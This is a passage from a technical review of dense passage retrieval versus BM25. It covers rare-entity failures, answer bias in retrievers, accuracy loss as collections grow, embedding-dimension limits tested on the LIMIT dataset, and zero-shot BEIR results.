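| DPR before further training | 25.4 | 70.0 | 54.1 |
| Both encoders trained further | 73.9 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Passage encoder only | 72.8 | 84.2 | 78.0 |
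| Question encoder only | 45.4 | 72.8 | 73.4 |
| BM25 | 75.3 | 85.0 | 72.6 |

Training the passage encoder alone worked almost as well as training both encoders. This is inconvenient because changing the passage encoder means recomputing all the stored passage vectors, while changing only the question encoder does not.

The proposed cause is that the passage vectors are crowded together. Sciavolino and colleagues plotted the passages that answer birthplace questions using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane. The points were bunched together before the further training and spread out afterwards.

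This could matter because a question with vector q ranks passage a above passage b when q · (a − b) is positive. If the passage encoder maps two biographies to almost the same point, the small difference between their vectors may reflect incidental wording instead of the two names. Training the question encoder changes q, but it can't add missing information about a name to a or b. The plot is only suggestive, since showing 768-dimensional vectors in two dimensions distorts the distances between them. Crowding also can't be equally severe everywhere, because training the question encoder alone recovered most of the gain on the creator questions and slightly outperformed BM25.

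Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, provide more direct evidence that DPR's vectors lose names. DPR's encoders started out as BERT, which has an output layer that turns a vector into a ranking of the words in its vocabulary. Ram and colleagues fed DPR's vectors into this layer, without further training, to see which words each vector represents most strongly. For the passage that answers "Where was Michael Jack born?", the word "michael" ranks low even though it is in the passage's title. They call this "token amnesia". Among questions for which BM25 had found a correct passage in its top five, DPR tended to miss the passage when a word shared by the question and the passage ranked low for the passage's vector.

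That is a correlation, but they also intervened. They changed each question and passage vector by adding a sum of vectors for the words in its text, weighted by idf. This raised DPR's top-20 accuracy on EntityQuestions from 49.7% to 65.4% without retraining the encoders. When they left out the idf weights, accuracy on the development questions was 57.7% instead of 65.2%. Another part of the gap arises because BERT splits rare words into pieces. BM25's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 66.2% when Ram and colleagues had it match BERT's word pieces instead of whole words.

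### Repairs through training

Sciavolino and colleagues tried the obvious fix of adding entity questions to the training data. They used questions about one relation at a time, either alone or mixed with Natural Questions.

| Further training on | Natural Questions | The trained relation | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 25.4 (birthplace) | 49.7 |
| Birthplace | 62.8 | 74.3 | 56.2 |
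| Birthplace and Natural Questions | 70.8 | 52.0 | 47.4 |
| Headquarters | 71.6 | 80.3 | 53.3 |
| Headquarters and Natural Questions | 75.1 | 81.3 | 49.5 |
| Creator | 70.8 | 80.8 | 52.3 |
| Creator and Natural Questions | 72.6 | 72.3 | 44.1 |

Training DPR on one relation alone improved its accuracy on that relation but lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions by 8 to 17 points, and its average over all of EntityQuestions stayed far below BM25's 72.0%. Mixing in Natural Questions preserved some of the accuracy on that dataset, but the EntityQuestions average then ended up slightly or clearly below its starting point. Training on questions about birthplaces evidently does little to improve accuracy on questions about spouses or record labels.

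DPR did better on EntityQuestions when its training questions were more varied. PAQ is a collection of 65 million questions that a model generated from Wikipedia passages. Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR on 70,000 of them, each about a different passage, and retrained another DPR on Natural Questions with the same small batches. Without any training on entity questions, the PAQ model reached 59.3% on EntityQuestions and the Natural Questions model reached 45.1%. The two training sets are similar in size, so the gain probably comes from PAQ's wider range of subjects and question types.

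They then froze each passage encoder and trained a separate question encoder for each of the 24 relations. This raised the PAQ model to 68.4% and the Natural Questions model to 61.6%. A single question encoder for all the relations reached 65.4% and 53.0%. With PAQ passage vectors, the specialised encoders beat BM25 on many relations that don't concern people, such as where an organisation was founded (79.9% against 74.4%), but remained 20 points behind it on spouses and 22 on children. In practice, the 24-encoder version would need a way to tell which relation a question is about.

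Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021), in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*, trained a dense model to imitate BM25 and combined it with an ordinary dense retriever. The combination outperformed the best dense and sparse retrievers of the time on tests that included EntityQuestions. This is evidence that dense vectors can match rare names.

### Retests on newer models

Newer dense retrievers have largely caught up with BM25 in average score. *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025) reports top-20 accuracy on EntityQuestions of 72.4% for e5-base, 71.0% for bge-base and 70.8% for gte-base, compared with 71.2% for BM25. All three are general-purpose dense retrievers about the size of DPR. Much of the improvement may come from better pretraining. In the same paper, DPR trained in the usual way reached 70.9% when it started from RetroMAE,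 a version of BERT pretrained for retrieval, and 56.8% when it started from plain BERT.

Their own method gives the encoder a separate vector for each of 7.2 million Wikipedia entities. A dictionary detects names in the text, and an extra layer on top of BERT mixes the matching entity vectors into the output. Each entity vector is the average of BERT's output over Wikipedia sentences that mention the entity, with the name hidden. The vectors stay fixed during training, so new entities can be added later. The method raised DPR from 56.8% to 69.4% and bge-base from 71.0% to 76.8%. Part of the benefit may not depend on knowledge about the entities, because the BERT version reached 64.9% with randomly initialised entity vectors, which contain no facts. Giving each name a distinctive vector apparently helps a lot, which fits the evidence that ordinary DPR vectors lose names.

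Averages can hide results on the rarest entities. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided the questions by how common the entity is, and also used PopQA, a similar set of 14,300 questions made from Wikidata facts. It scored results with the usual string test, which checks whether any of the first ten passages contains the answer, and with a second test, which checks whether those ten include the opening paragraph of the entity's own Wikipedia article. The table shows PopQA results for entities with a frequency of 10 to 100 ("rare") and above 10,000 ("common").

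| | Rare, answer string | Rare, opening paragraph | Common, answer string | Common, opening paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 66.9 |
| Contriever | 52.3 | 61.2 | 80.0 | 87.3 |
| BGE-M3 | 53.9 | 66.4 | 82.4 | 89.7 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 55.0 | 71.8 | 89.9 | 94.5 |
| RPDR | 74.5 | 74.3 | 81.3 | 88.3 |

How dense models compare with BM25 on rare entities depends on what counts as a hit. On the string test, the three existing dense models (Contriever, BGE-M3 and NV-Embed-v2) trail BM25 by 8 to 10 points on rare entities and lead it by 26 to 36 on common ones. On EntityQuestions the gap for rare entities is smaller, and NV-Embed-v2 matches BM25 at ten passages. On the opening-paragraph test, every dense model beats BM25 on rare entities. This may be because the opening paragraph often lacks the requested fact, while BM25 returns other passages that mention the name and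 happen to include it. Zhang and colleagues chose the opening paragraphs with a script and advise treating the scores on this test as a reference only.

To improve retrieval for rare entities, Zhang and colleagues developed RPDR. They generated about 86,000 questions for PopQA from Wikidata facts about less popular subjects, and trained a second model to reconstruct a text from its vector. They then trained Contriever further on the 22,000 questions whose names the second model could recover. Training on all 86,000 also helped with rare entities (72.1%) but lowered accuracy on common ones from Contriever's original 80.0% to 73.4%. The generated questions follow templates much like those of the test, so RPDR's success mostly confirms that dense models can handle rare names once they have trained on similar questions. Of 50 failures that Zhang and colleagues examined, 72% involved names that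 are hard to encode. For the actor Edwin Wallock, the model returned a passage about Charles Edwin, an eighteenth-century member of parliament. A small classifier that sends each question to either RPDR or BM25 raised accuracy on rare entities from 74.5% to 79.1%.

Some entities seem to be hard to find whatever the query. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled entities and searched for each one's opening Wikipedia paragraph, using the paragraphs of entities linked to it in Wikidata as queries. A search was a hit if the paragraph ranked in the top 50 of 800 candidates, which would happen about 6% of the time by chance. Contriever averaged about 11%. An entity's hit rate was largely predictable from its vector alone, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.78 across eight retrievers. Linked entities can be only loosely related, so these rates are not comparable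 with accuracy on real questions. But their predictability suggests, as the crowded birthplace passages did, that a passage's position among the vectors affects its chances of being found, regardless of the question.

### When the expected answer and the question conflict

A retriever's encoder starts as a language model that has already absorbed many facts, so a question's vector may contain a guess at the answer. In an example from Ram and colleagues, "nine" is among the words represented most strongly in DPR's vector for a question about how many judges serve on the US Supreme Court. The search may then favour passages that contain the guess over passages that express the relation the question asks about. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight retrievers for this tendency in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*.

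They generated one-sentence passages from T-REx facts. For a question about the citizenship of Mukul Roy, the expected answer is India. The first comparison sets "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" against the same sentence with "Bulgaria". Both sentences express the right relation, so a retriever that ignored the answer would choose each half the time. The second comparison sets "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" against "Mukul Roy died in India", which contains the expected answer but doesn't address the question. A retriever that followed the question would never choose the second sentence. The table shows how often five of the retrievers chose the passage with the expected answer.

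| | Same relation in both passages | Expected answer with the wrong relation |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

Newer models are thus more prone to this than DPR. Avigad and colleagues also measured how probable the answer was relative to the other candidate, according to each model's word-prediction layer. The higher this relative probability, the more the retrieval scores favoured the passage containing the answer, for every retriever and in both comparisons. In the half of the examples where it was highest, Qwen3-Embedding-8B gave the passage with the wrong relation the higher score 75.0% of the time, against 55.0% in the other half.

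These rates don't measure errors in ordinary searches, because Avigad and colleagues used only examples in which the model already favoured the expected answer and both candidate answers were single tokens. The results also vary widely by relation. Qwen3-Embedding-8B never preferred the wrong passage for questions about diplomatic relations, but did so 97.7% of the time for questions about a subject's country. Some of the wrong relations in the country questions are close to the right one, since an organisation headquartered in a country usually belongs to that country.

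The bias may explain part of DPR's popularity bias, though neither group tested the connection. A correct guess in the question's vector would help to find the right passage for a famous subject, but for an obscure one the guess would be missing or wrong. The bias also appears outside template sentences. When Avigad and colleagues ran searches for questions with several correct answers from the QAMPARI dataset, every retriever tended to rank evidence for the answer its language model favoured above evidence for the others.

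## What happens as the collection grows

EntityQuestions tested DPR with new questions on the same passages. Another test keeps the questions and their correct passages but adds more incorrect ones. Retrieval gets harder for any method as the corpus grows, so the useful comparison is whether dense retrieval loses accuracy faster than BM25. Reimers and Gurevych (2020) argued in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* that it can, and that shorter vectors make the problem worse.

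### The chance of a false positive

Suppose one passage in a corpus of n is right for a question, and each of the others has a small chance p of scoring higher. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one wrong passage comes out on top is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)

If p is one in a billion, P is about 2% for 22 million passages, roughly the size of Wikipedia. For 906 million passages, the size of the web corpus on which BM25 later outperformed DPR, P is about 60%, even though the encoder is no worse.

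To estimate p, Reimers and Gurevych treat every vector as a point on a sphere. The right passage lies at some angle θ from the question, and a wrong passage beats it only by landing closer, inside the circular cap that θ marks out. If the passage vectors lie evenly over the sphere, p is the cap's share of the surface:

p = ½ × I((d − 1)/2, ½), evaluated at sin²θ

Here d is the number of dimensions and I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which statistical software can compute. At an angle of 60 degrees, the cap covers a quarter of an ordinary sphere, but only about one part in 90,000 in 64 dimensions and one part in 1.2 billion in 128. DPR's vectors have 768 dimensions, so the share is below 10^−49 and errors should practically never happen.

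These errors do happen, because real vectors are neither independent nor evenly spread. Encoders built on models like BERT place their vectors in a narrow cone, so a wrong passage is much closer to the question than under the formula's assumptions. Reimers and Gurevych therefore treat the formula as a lower bound on the error rate.

*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk without assuming an even spread. In its experiments, the scores of irrelevant documents for a given query roughly followed a normal distribution, so the risk depends on how many standard deviations the right passage's score is above the average wrong one. Six standard deviations correspond to the one-in-a-billion case. At five, p is about 2.9 in ten million, so about 6 wrong passages would outrank the right one among 22 million, and about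 260 among 906 million. The right passage would be in the top 20 on Wikipedia and far outside it on the web. These figures depend on the extreme tail of the distribution, where a normal curve may fit poorly.

### Adding real passages

Reimers and Gurevych tested the argument on MS MARCO. They began with an index of only the 7,433 passages marked relevant to its 6,980 development questions, then added randomly chosen passages until the index held all 8.8 million. Their dense model was a small relative of BERT, trained on MS MARCO with a loss much like DPR's. They trained versions with and without hard negatives, and with vectors of the usual 768 dimensions or fewer. The table gives MRR at 10, multiplied by 100.

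| Passages in the index | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.93 | 63.88 | 40.14 | 17.56 |
| Dense, no hard negatives, 128 numbers | 87.50 | 68.63 | 39.76 | 15.71 |
| Dense, no hard negatives, 768 numbers | 88.99 | 71.06 | 42.24 | 17.34 |
| Dense, hard negatives, 128 numbers | 90.32 | 77.92 | 54.45 | 27.34 |
| Dense, hard negatives, 768 numbers | 91.48 | 79.42 | 56.05 | 28.55 |

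When trained without hard negatives, the 768-dimensional model leads BM25 by nine points in the smallest index and trails it slightly in the largest. Testing on only 10,000 or even a million passages would have led to the wrong conclusion about which is better in the largest index. With hard negatives, the dense model stays ahead of BM25 at every index size.

Reimers and Gurevych summarise the trend with a relative error rate, which divides the dense model's shortfall from a perfect score by BM25's. For the best model, it rises from 42.5% to 86.7%. But this ratio approaches 100% as both scores approach zero, so part of the rise only reflects a harder task. The best model leads BM25 by 11.6 points at 10,000 passages, 15.9 at a million and 11.0 at 8.8 million. Its score at 8.8 million passages is 31% of its score at 10,000, compared with 22% for BM25. Only the scores of models trained without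 hard negatives clearly fall faster than BM25's.

Vector length had a consistent but modest effect. Cutting the vectors to a sixth of their length lowered the score of the model with hard negatives by 1.2 points on the full corpus, whereas leaving out the hard negatives lowered it by 11.2. This fits the purpose of hard negatives, since a larger corpus contains more passages that look right but aren't.

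### Nonsense under real titles

Some of the added passages may have been good answers that nobody had marked. To rule this out, Reimers and Gurevych filled an index with the marked passages and up to 100 million strings of random letters and spaces. They then counted the questions for which a random string ranked above the right passage.

They also tested DPR on 1,772 Natural Questions development questions. DPR encodes each passage together with its article's title, so they gave the nonsense paragraphs three kinds of title: random strings, titles drawn from more than six million Wikipedia articles, and titles only from the articles in the development set.

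| Nonsense passages in the index | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, MS MARCO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dense with hard negatives, 768 numbers, MS MARCO | 2.12% | 3.32% | 5.09% | 7.03% |
| DPR, random titles | 0.17% | 0.28% | 0.34% | 0.51% |
| DPR, real Wikipedia titles | 2.48% | 5.59% | 9.31% | 12.08% |
| DPR, titles from the development set | 4.18% | 5.36% | 6.66% | 8.01% |

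Random strings rarely mislead BM25 because they almost never contain a word from the question. They rarely mislead DPR either when their titles are also nonsense. With 100 million paragraphs, DPR fails on 24 times as many questions when the titles are real as when they are nonsense, so a fitting title can evidently bring a passage close to a question even if the text below it is gibberish. On the web, a title may be missing or may be only the site's name or a slogan, so DPR loses this signal or gets a misleading one.

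However, the zero for BM25 and the 12.08% for DPR come from different tests. Reimers and Gurevych did not run BM25 on the passages with real titles, where it would have had words to match.

The error rates are far above what the formula predicts, but they grow slowly. If every question had the same p, an error rate of 2.12% with 100,000 strings would imply near-certain failure with 100 million, but the measured rate is 7.03%. Presumably a few questions are very prone to error and most are hardly prone at all. The random strings also resemble each other, so their vectors are close together, and a thousand times as many strings multiply the risk by much less than a thousand. Either way, the formula with a single p cannot predict the error rate at one corpus size from the rate at another.

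Nonsense is also a poor substitute for web pages. The encoders never trained on random letters, so where they place such text is partly accidental, and a simple filter would remove it anyway. A real web page can outrank the right passage because it covers the same subject, repeats the question's words, or contains a copy of the answer that isn't marked as correct. The experiment shows that DPR can rank worthless text highly, but not how often ordinary text would displace the right passage.

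### Later tests with real documents

Experiments with newer models give conflicting results on whether BM25 holds up better. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compares question-answering systems on nested collections of 1,144 to 511,959 documents. From the smallest collection to the largest, the BM25 system's score falls by about a third, from 74.7 to 50.5, and the dense retrieval system's falls by about half, from 58.1 to 29.9. But the dense system was already 17 points behind in the smallest collection, so growth added only about 4 points to the final gap of 21.

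In *As We May Search* (2026), by contrast, dense retrieval outperforms BM25 at every collection size from 1,000 to a million MS MARCO documents, on 200 queries. The standardised difference between the two is larger at 500,000 documents (0.73) than at 5,000 (0.45). The queries are web search questions, which suit many dense models.

Accuracy can fall even in a small collection when the added documents are similar to the right ones. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) follows 32 queries whose right documents stay in the index throughout. Growing the index from 54 to 1,128 documents lowers recall at 10 from 0.975 to 0.750 for BGE-M3, a recent dense retriever.

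Training a model on the subject it will search slows its decline as the collection grows. *FormBench* (2026) tests ten embedding models (dense encoders sold or released for general use) on patents for chemical and other formulations, increasing the number of distracting passages from about 23,000 to 749,000. Over that range, nDCG at 10 drops by 82% for Voyage-3.5, a commercial model, and by 45% for the openly released Qwen3 model. After further training on the patents, the drop for Qwen3 is 31%.

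Adding documents also affects the two methods differently. A dense model's score for a passage depends only on the question and that passage, so new documents can lower the right passage's rank but never raise it. BM25's idf weights depend on the whole corpus, so new documents can reorder the old ones. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test for AI agents that research hard questions, adding a large set of general web pages improved BM25 on every measure and lowered the scores of two dense retrievers, but the order of the systems did not change. BM25 probably improved because its idf weights became more accurate. Nobody had judged the added pages for relevance, though, so any relevant ones counted as errors.

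### Which sets of passages a vector can return

The false-positive argument is about one right passage among many wrong ones, but a separate argument applies when a question has several right passages. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how long vectors must be for every possible set of k passages to be the top k for some query.

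They require a safety gap. For each set there must be a query vector that scores every passage in the set at least 2γ above every passage outside it, with all vectors of length 1. Take two different sets, S and T. Some passage a belongs only to S and some passage b only to T. The query vector for S has to score a above b by 2γ, and the query vector for T has to do the reverse, which is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions limits how many there can be:

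C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and so d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from n. A million passages contain about 5 × 10^11 pairs, and with γ = 0.1 the vectors need at least 12 numbers. Some other values:

| Passages | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 million | 14 | 61 | 521 | 4,257 |
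| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

The required vector length depends much more on the size of the sets than on the size of the corpus. Even for a billion passages and sets of 100, it stays below DPR's 768 dimensions. The bound also assumes that users might want any combination of passages, but only one or a few passages answer a typical factual question.

The minimum vector length may not be enough in practice, so Weller and colleagues also looked for working vectors directly. They adjusted the query and passage vectors, without using text or an encoder, until every pair of passages could be retrieved together. For each vector length, they recorded the corpus size at which this stopped working. Extrapolating from short vectors, they estimated the limit at about 1.7 million passages for vectors of 768 numbers and 250 million for vectors of 4,096.

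### The LIMIT test

To see whether real models run into such a limit, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short invented profiles and 1,000 queries. Each profile lists what a person likes, as in "Jon Durben likes Quokkas and Apples" but with many more items, and a typical query is "Who likes Quokkas?" Each query has exactly two correct profiles, and the correct profiles all come from the same group of 46. That group can form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

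The task is trivial for a person, but the dense models did badly. According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a news summary of the paper, the best of them, Promptriever, had a recall at 100 of 19%, compared with 65% for a version of ColBERT and nearly 90% for BM25. When Weller and colleagues kept only the 46 relevant profiles, every dense model put fewer than 60% of the right ones in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model that read all 46 profiles and all the queries at once, answered every query correctly.

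On LIMIT, as on EntityQuestions, matching a distinctive word helps a retriever. To remove that advantage, Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, below the scores of most of the dense models, while a Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 38.9%.

They also tested whether the models did poorly only because they hadn't been trained on lists of likes. Training one model on similar examples with other attributes raised its recall at 10 from near zero to at most 2.8%. Training it on the test queries worked much better, so they concluded that unfamiliar text was not the cause of the low recall.

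### Replies to the geometric explanation

Several papers of 2026 accept that dense models fail on LIMIT but dispute that the length of the vectors is to blame. Archish S and colleagues point out that five numbers per vector are enough for LIMIT. Number the passages and give passage j the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). If passages 3 and 7 are right, the query vector holds the coefficients of the polynomial

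−(x − 2.5)(x − 3.5)(x − 6.5)(x − 7.5)

The inner product of the two vectors is the polynomial's value at x = j, which is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number. The same method works for any corpus size, using vectors of 2k + 1 numbers to retrieve sets of k passages. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the same figure by a related construction in *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, and conclude that the difficulty lies in learning the vectors.

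Such vectors would be useless in practice because their numbers grow too large. For passage 50,000, the last number is about 6 × 10^18, and once all vectors are scaled to length 1, the gaps between scores become too small for a computer's ordinary number formats. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this precision problem. The gap γ in Weller and colleagues' current bound matters for the same reason, since the five-number construction leaves almost no gap between scores.

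Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) settle the version with a gap in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* They prove that a vector length proportional to k × log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient to attain the largest possible gap, up to a constant factor. For pairs of passages, growing the collection from 22 million to 906 million would require vectors only about a quarter longer. They also found that the loss Weller and colleagues used to adjust their free vectors, which is the same type as DPR's, needs much longer vectors than another common loss. The limits of 1.7 million and 250 million passages may therefore partly reflect the training method.

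The benefit of training on LIMIT remains disputed. Archish S and colleagues raised a small Qwen3 model's recall at 10 from about 1% to 40%, far above Weller and colleagues' 2.8%. But they split LIMIT's queries at random, so the same 46 profiles were right answers in both the training and test sets. The trained model's recall at 50 was 100%, which a model that always returned those 46 profiles would also achieve. When they tested the model on a version of LIMIT with different, simpler words, its recall was zero. Training also cut its recall at 100 on MS MARCO from 63% to 38%.

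Longer vectors help ordinary retrieval somewhat. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained models on MS MARCO with vectors of 32 to 28,672 numbers. On questions similar to the training data, accuracy kept improving as vectors got longer, but by smaller and smaller amounts. On tasks unlike the training data, the effect was less predictable, and longer vectors sometimes did worse.

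In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured how well existing passage vectors could work with better query vectors. For 20 datasets, including LIMIT and seven from BEIR, they kept each model's passage vectors fixed and used the known right answers to compute query vectors that ranked those answers as high as possible. These query vectors reached at least 95% recall on nearly all the datasets, while the models' own query encoders rarely exceeded 50%, even after further training. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, a trained Qwen3 model had a recall of 98.2% on training queries and 24.5% on new ones.

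This ceiling is generous, because a vector with hundreds of numbers can often be fitted to a handful of answers known in advance, but an encoder may not be able to work out that vector from the question's text. Sciavolino and colleagues' results suggest this, since training DPR's question encoder alone often recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The largest corpora Wikum and colleagues tested also had only about 500,000 documents.

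Models that keep several vectors per passage avoid much of the difficulty. Wikum and colleagues found that, after training on LIMIT, a ColBERT model reached a recall of 0.998 on new queries, compared with 0.068 for the Qwen3 model. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that, for some collections of queries and documents, single vectors would have to be exponentially long to rank every right document first, while several vectors of manageable total size are enough. Models with several vectors per passage need a larger index and are slower at scoring.

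## Zero-shot tests on eighteen other search tasks

Retrieval is harder in larger collections, but DPR also does badly in very small ones. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with 5,183 paper abstracts to search, the released DPR-Multi (QA) model scores less than half as high as BM25. SciFact is part of BEIR, the benchmark on which Thakur and colleagues compared ten search systems. Their tests are zero-shot, meaning a model gets no training examples from the dataset it searches. Before BEIR, researchers had mostly trained retrievers on Natural Questions or MS MARCO and tested them on other questions from the same source.

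### What BEIR tests

BEIR's 18 datasets cover nine tasks. Depending on the dataset, the system must find the answer to a question, evidence for a claim, the papers that a given paper cites, earlier copies of a forum question, arguments on a debated topic, or tweets about a news story. The smallest collection has 3,633 documents and the largest almost 15 million. Average document length ranges from 11 to 635 words. Many queries are not questions. SCIDOCS uses titles of scientific papers, and ArguAna uses arguments of about 193 words, for which the system must find the best counterargument.

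Thakur and colleagues ran released models unchanged and kept only the first 512 word pieces of each document. BM25 had the same settings as in the DPR experiments. They chose DPR-Multi (QA) to represent DPR because it did better than the version trained on Natural Questions alone. The table gives nDCG at 10 for 11 of the datasets and for MS MARCO, which they report separately because most of the neural models were trained on it.

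| Dataset | Query | Documents | BM25 | DPR-Multi (QA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google question | 2.7 million Wikipedia passages | 0.329 | 0.474 |
| HotpotQA | question that needs two passages | 5.2 million Wikipedia passages | 0.603 | 0.391 |
| DBPedia | name, keywords or question | 4.6 million Wikipedia entries | 0.313 | 0.263 |
| FEVER | claim | 5.4 million Wikipedia introductions | 0.753 | 0.562 |
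| Climate-FEVER | claim about the climate | the same introductions | 0.213 | 0.148 |
| SciFact | scientific claim | 5,183 paper abstracts | 0.665 | 0.318 |
| TREC-COVID | question about COVID-19 | 171,332 research papers | 0.656 | 0.332 |
| BioASQ | biomedical question | 14.9 million research papers | 0.465 | 0.127 |
| ArguAna | argument | 8,674 arguments | 0.315 | 0.175 |
| Touché-2020 | debated question | 382,545 arguments | 0.367 | 0.131 |
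| Quora | question | 522,931 other questions | 0.789 | 0.248 |
| MS MARCO | Bing question | 8.8 million web passages | 0.228 | 0.177 |

DPR beats BM25 only on Natural Questions, which supplied part of its training data, and loses on the other 17 datasets and on MS MARCO. Thakur and colleagues report that DPR scores 47.7% below BM25 on average. That average seems to exclude Natural Questions; including it reduces the gap to about 42%. The size of the collection does not predict the gap. DPR scores 52% below BM25 on SciFact, which has 5,183 abstracts, and 25% below on FEVER, which has 5.4 million introductions.

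### Same encyclopedia, different queries

FEVER comes closest to changing only the queries. Its documents are Wikipedia introductions averaging 85 words, much like the passages DPR trained on, and each comes with its title. The queries are claims such as "DodgeBall: A True Underdog Story is an American movie from 2004". DPR goes from 44% above BM25 to 25% below it. BM25 benefits because the claims often include the name of the page's subject.

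The difference between claims and questions cannot fully explain why DPR trails BM25, however. HotpotQA also searches Wikipedia and its queries are questions, yet DPR trails BM25 there by 35%, more than on FEVER. Many HotpotQA questions describe one thing by its relation to another, and DPR's training data included few questions of that type. Unfamiliar questions can evidently hurt DPR's performance as much as a switch from questions to claims.

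DPR still does better when the text comes from Wikipedia, as its training data did. Its average shortfall is 27% on the four Wikipedia datasets other than Natural Questions and 54% on the thirteen datasets that draw on other sources.

DPR also trails BM25 by less further down the ranking. On FEVER its first 100 results contain 84.0% of the marked evidence, compared with 93.1% for BM25, so a reranker could recover much of what DPR ranks too low. On Quora a reranker would help little, because DPR's first 100 results contain only 47.0% of the right questions, compared with 97.3% for BM25. A plausible reason is that DPR has separate encoders for questions and passages, and Quora's "passages" are themselves questions, which the passage encoder never handled in training.

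### Dense models trained on web questions

DPR was the only neural model in the comparison that was not trained on MS MARCO. Two of the others, ANCE and TAS-B, are dense retrievers that encode each text as one vector. ANCE is trained with hard negatives found by searching the corpus with the model itself, and these are refreshed as the model improves. TAS-B was trained to reproduce the scores of a reranker and a ColBERT model. The last column of the table below shows results for a reranker that reorders BM25's top 100 results.

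| | BM25 | DPR-Multi (QA) | ANCE | TAS-B | ColBERT | BM25 and reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.228 | 0.177 | 0.388 | 0.408 | 0.401 | 0.413 |
| Natural Questions | 0.329 | 0.474 | 0.446 | 0.463 | 0.524 | 0.533 |
| FEVER | 0.753 | 0.562 | 0.669 | 0.700 | 0.771 | 0.819 |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.213 | 0.148 | 0.198 | 0.228 | 0.184 | 0.253 |
| SciFact | 0.665 | 0.318 | 0.507 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 0.688 |
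| Average difference from BM25 | – | −47.7% | −7.4% | −2.8% | +2.5% | +11% |

ANCE and TAS-B come much closer to BM25 than DPR does, but they still trail it on average, despite leading it by 16 to 18 points on MS MARCO. TAS-B beats BM25 on eight of the 18 datasets, ANCE on four, ColBERT on nine, and the reranker on all but the two argument datasets. For a collection of a million documents, the reranker takes 450 milliseconds per query on a graphics processor, compared with 350 for ColBERT and 19 for DPR. ColBERT's index for the same collection fills 20 GB, compared with 3 GB for DPR and 0.4 GB for BM25.

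Some sparse models also had trouble with new datasets. DeepCT and SPARTA, which learned from MS MARCO which words matter in a text, finished 27.9% and 20.3% below BM25. Their word weights apparently did not carry over to other kinds of text. A third sparse method, docT5query, adds questions that a document might answer to the document's text and then uses BM25 for scoring. It finished 1.6% above BM25 alone.

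DPR's own training method also does better with MS MARCO data. *BERM* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to MS MARCO, starting from RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. The resulting model averages 0.368 over 14 BEIR datasets, compared with 0.255 for DPR-Multi (QA) and 0.437 for BM25. Almost all of the gain comes from datasets outside Wikipedia. Quora rises from 0.248 to 0.842, TREC-COVID from 0.332 to 0.561 and SciFact from 0.318 to 0.478. FEVER rises only from 0.562 to 0.589, while HotpotQA and DBPedia fall slightly. Some of the improvement may come from RoBERTa.

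These results make it hard to choose a model for a new collection. Khramtsova, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search*, found that a model's score on its training dataset does not reliably predict its score elsewhere. They also tried methods from computer vision that rank models without labelled data, but these did not reliably pick good retrievers.

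### Swapping the training questions and the training passages

DPR-Multi (QA) differs from the models trained on MS MARCO in its training questions, passages and method. In *A Thorough Examination on Zero-shot Dense Retrieval*, Ren, Qu and colleagues (2022) varied the questions and passages separately. They trained every model with RocketQAv2, which trains a dense retriever and a reranker together, and tested each model on the same six BEIR datasets.

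Natural Questions has no marked passages in MS MARCO, so to pair the two, Ren and colleagues labelled retrieved MS MARCO passages by whether they contained the short answer, a method similar to the one used for TriviaQA in DPR's training. The table shows MRR at 10, multiplied by 100, for three of the six targets and for the average of all six.

| Training questions | Training passages | SciFact | FiQA (finance) | Quora | Average of six |
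|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 41.2 | 24.5 | 76.1 | 33.1 |
| Natural Questions | MS MARCO | 33.7 | 17.9 | 72.0 | 29.2 |
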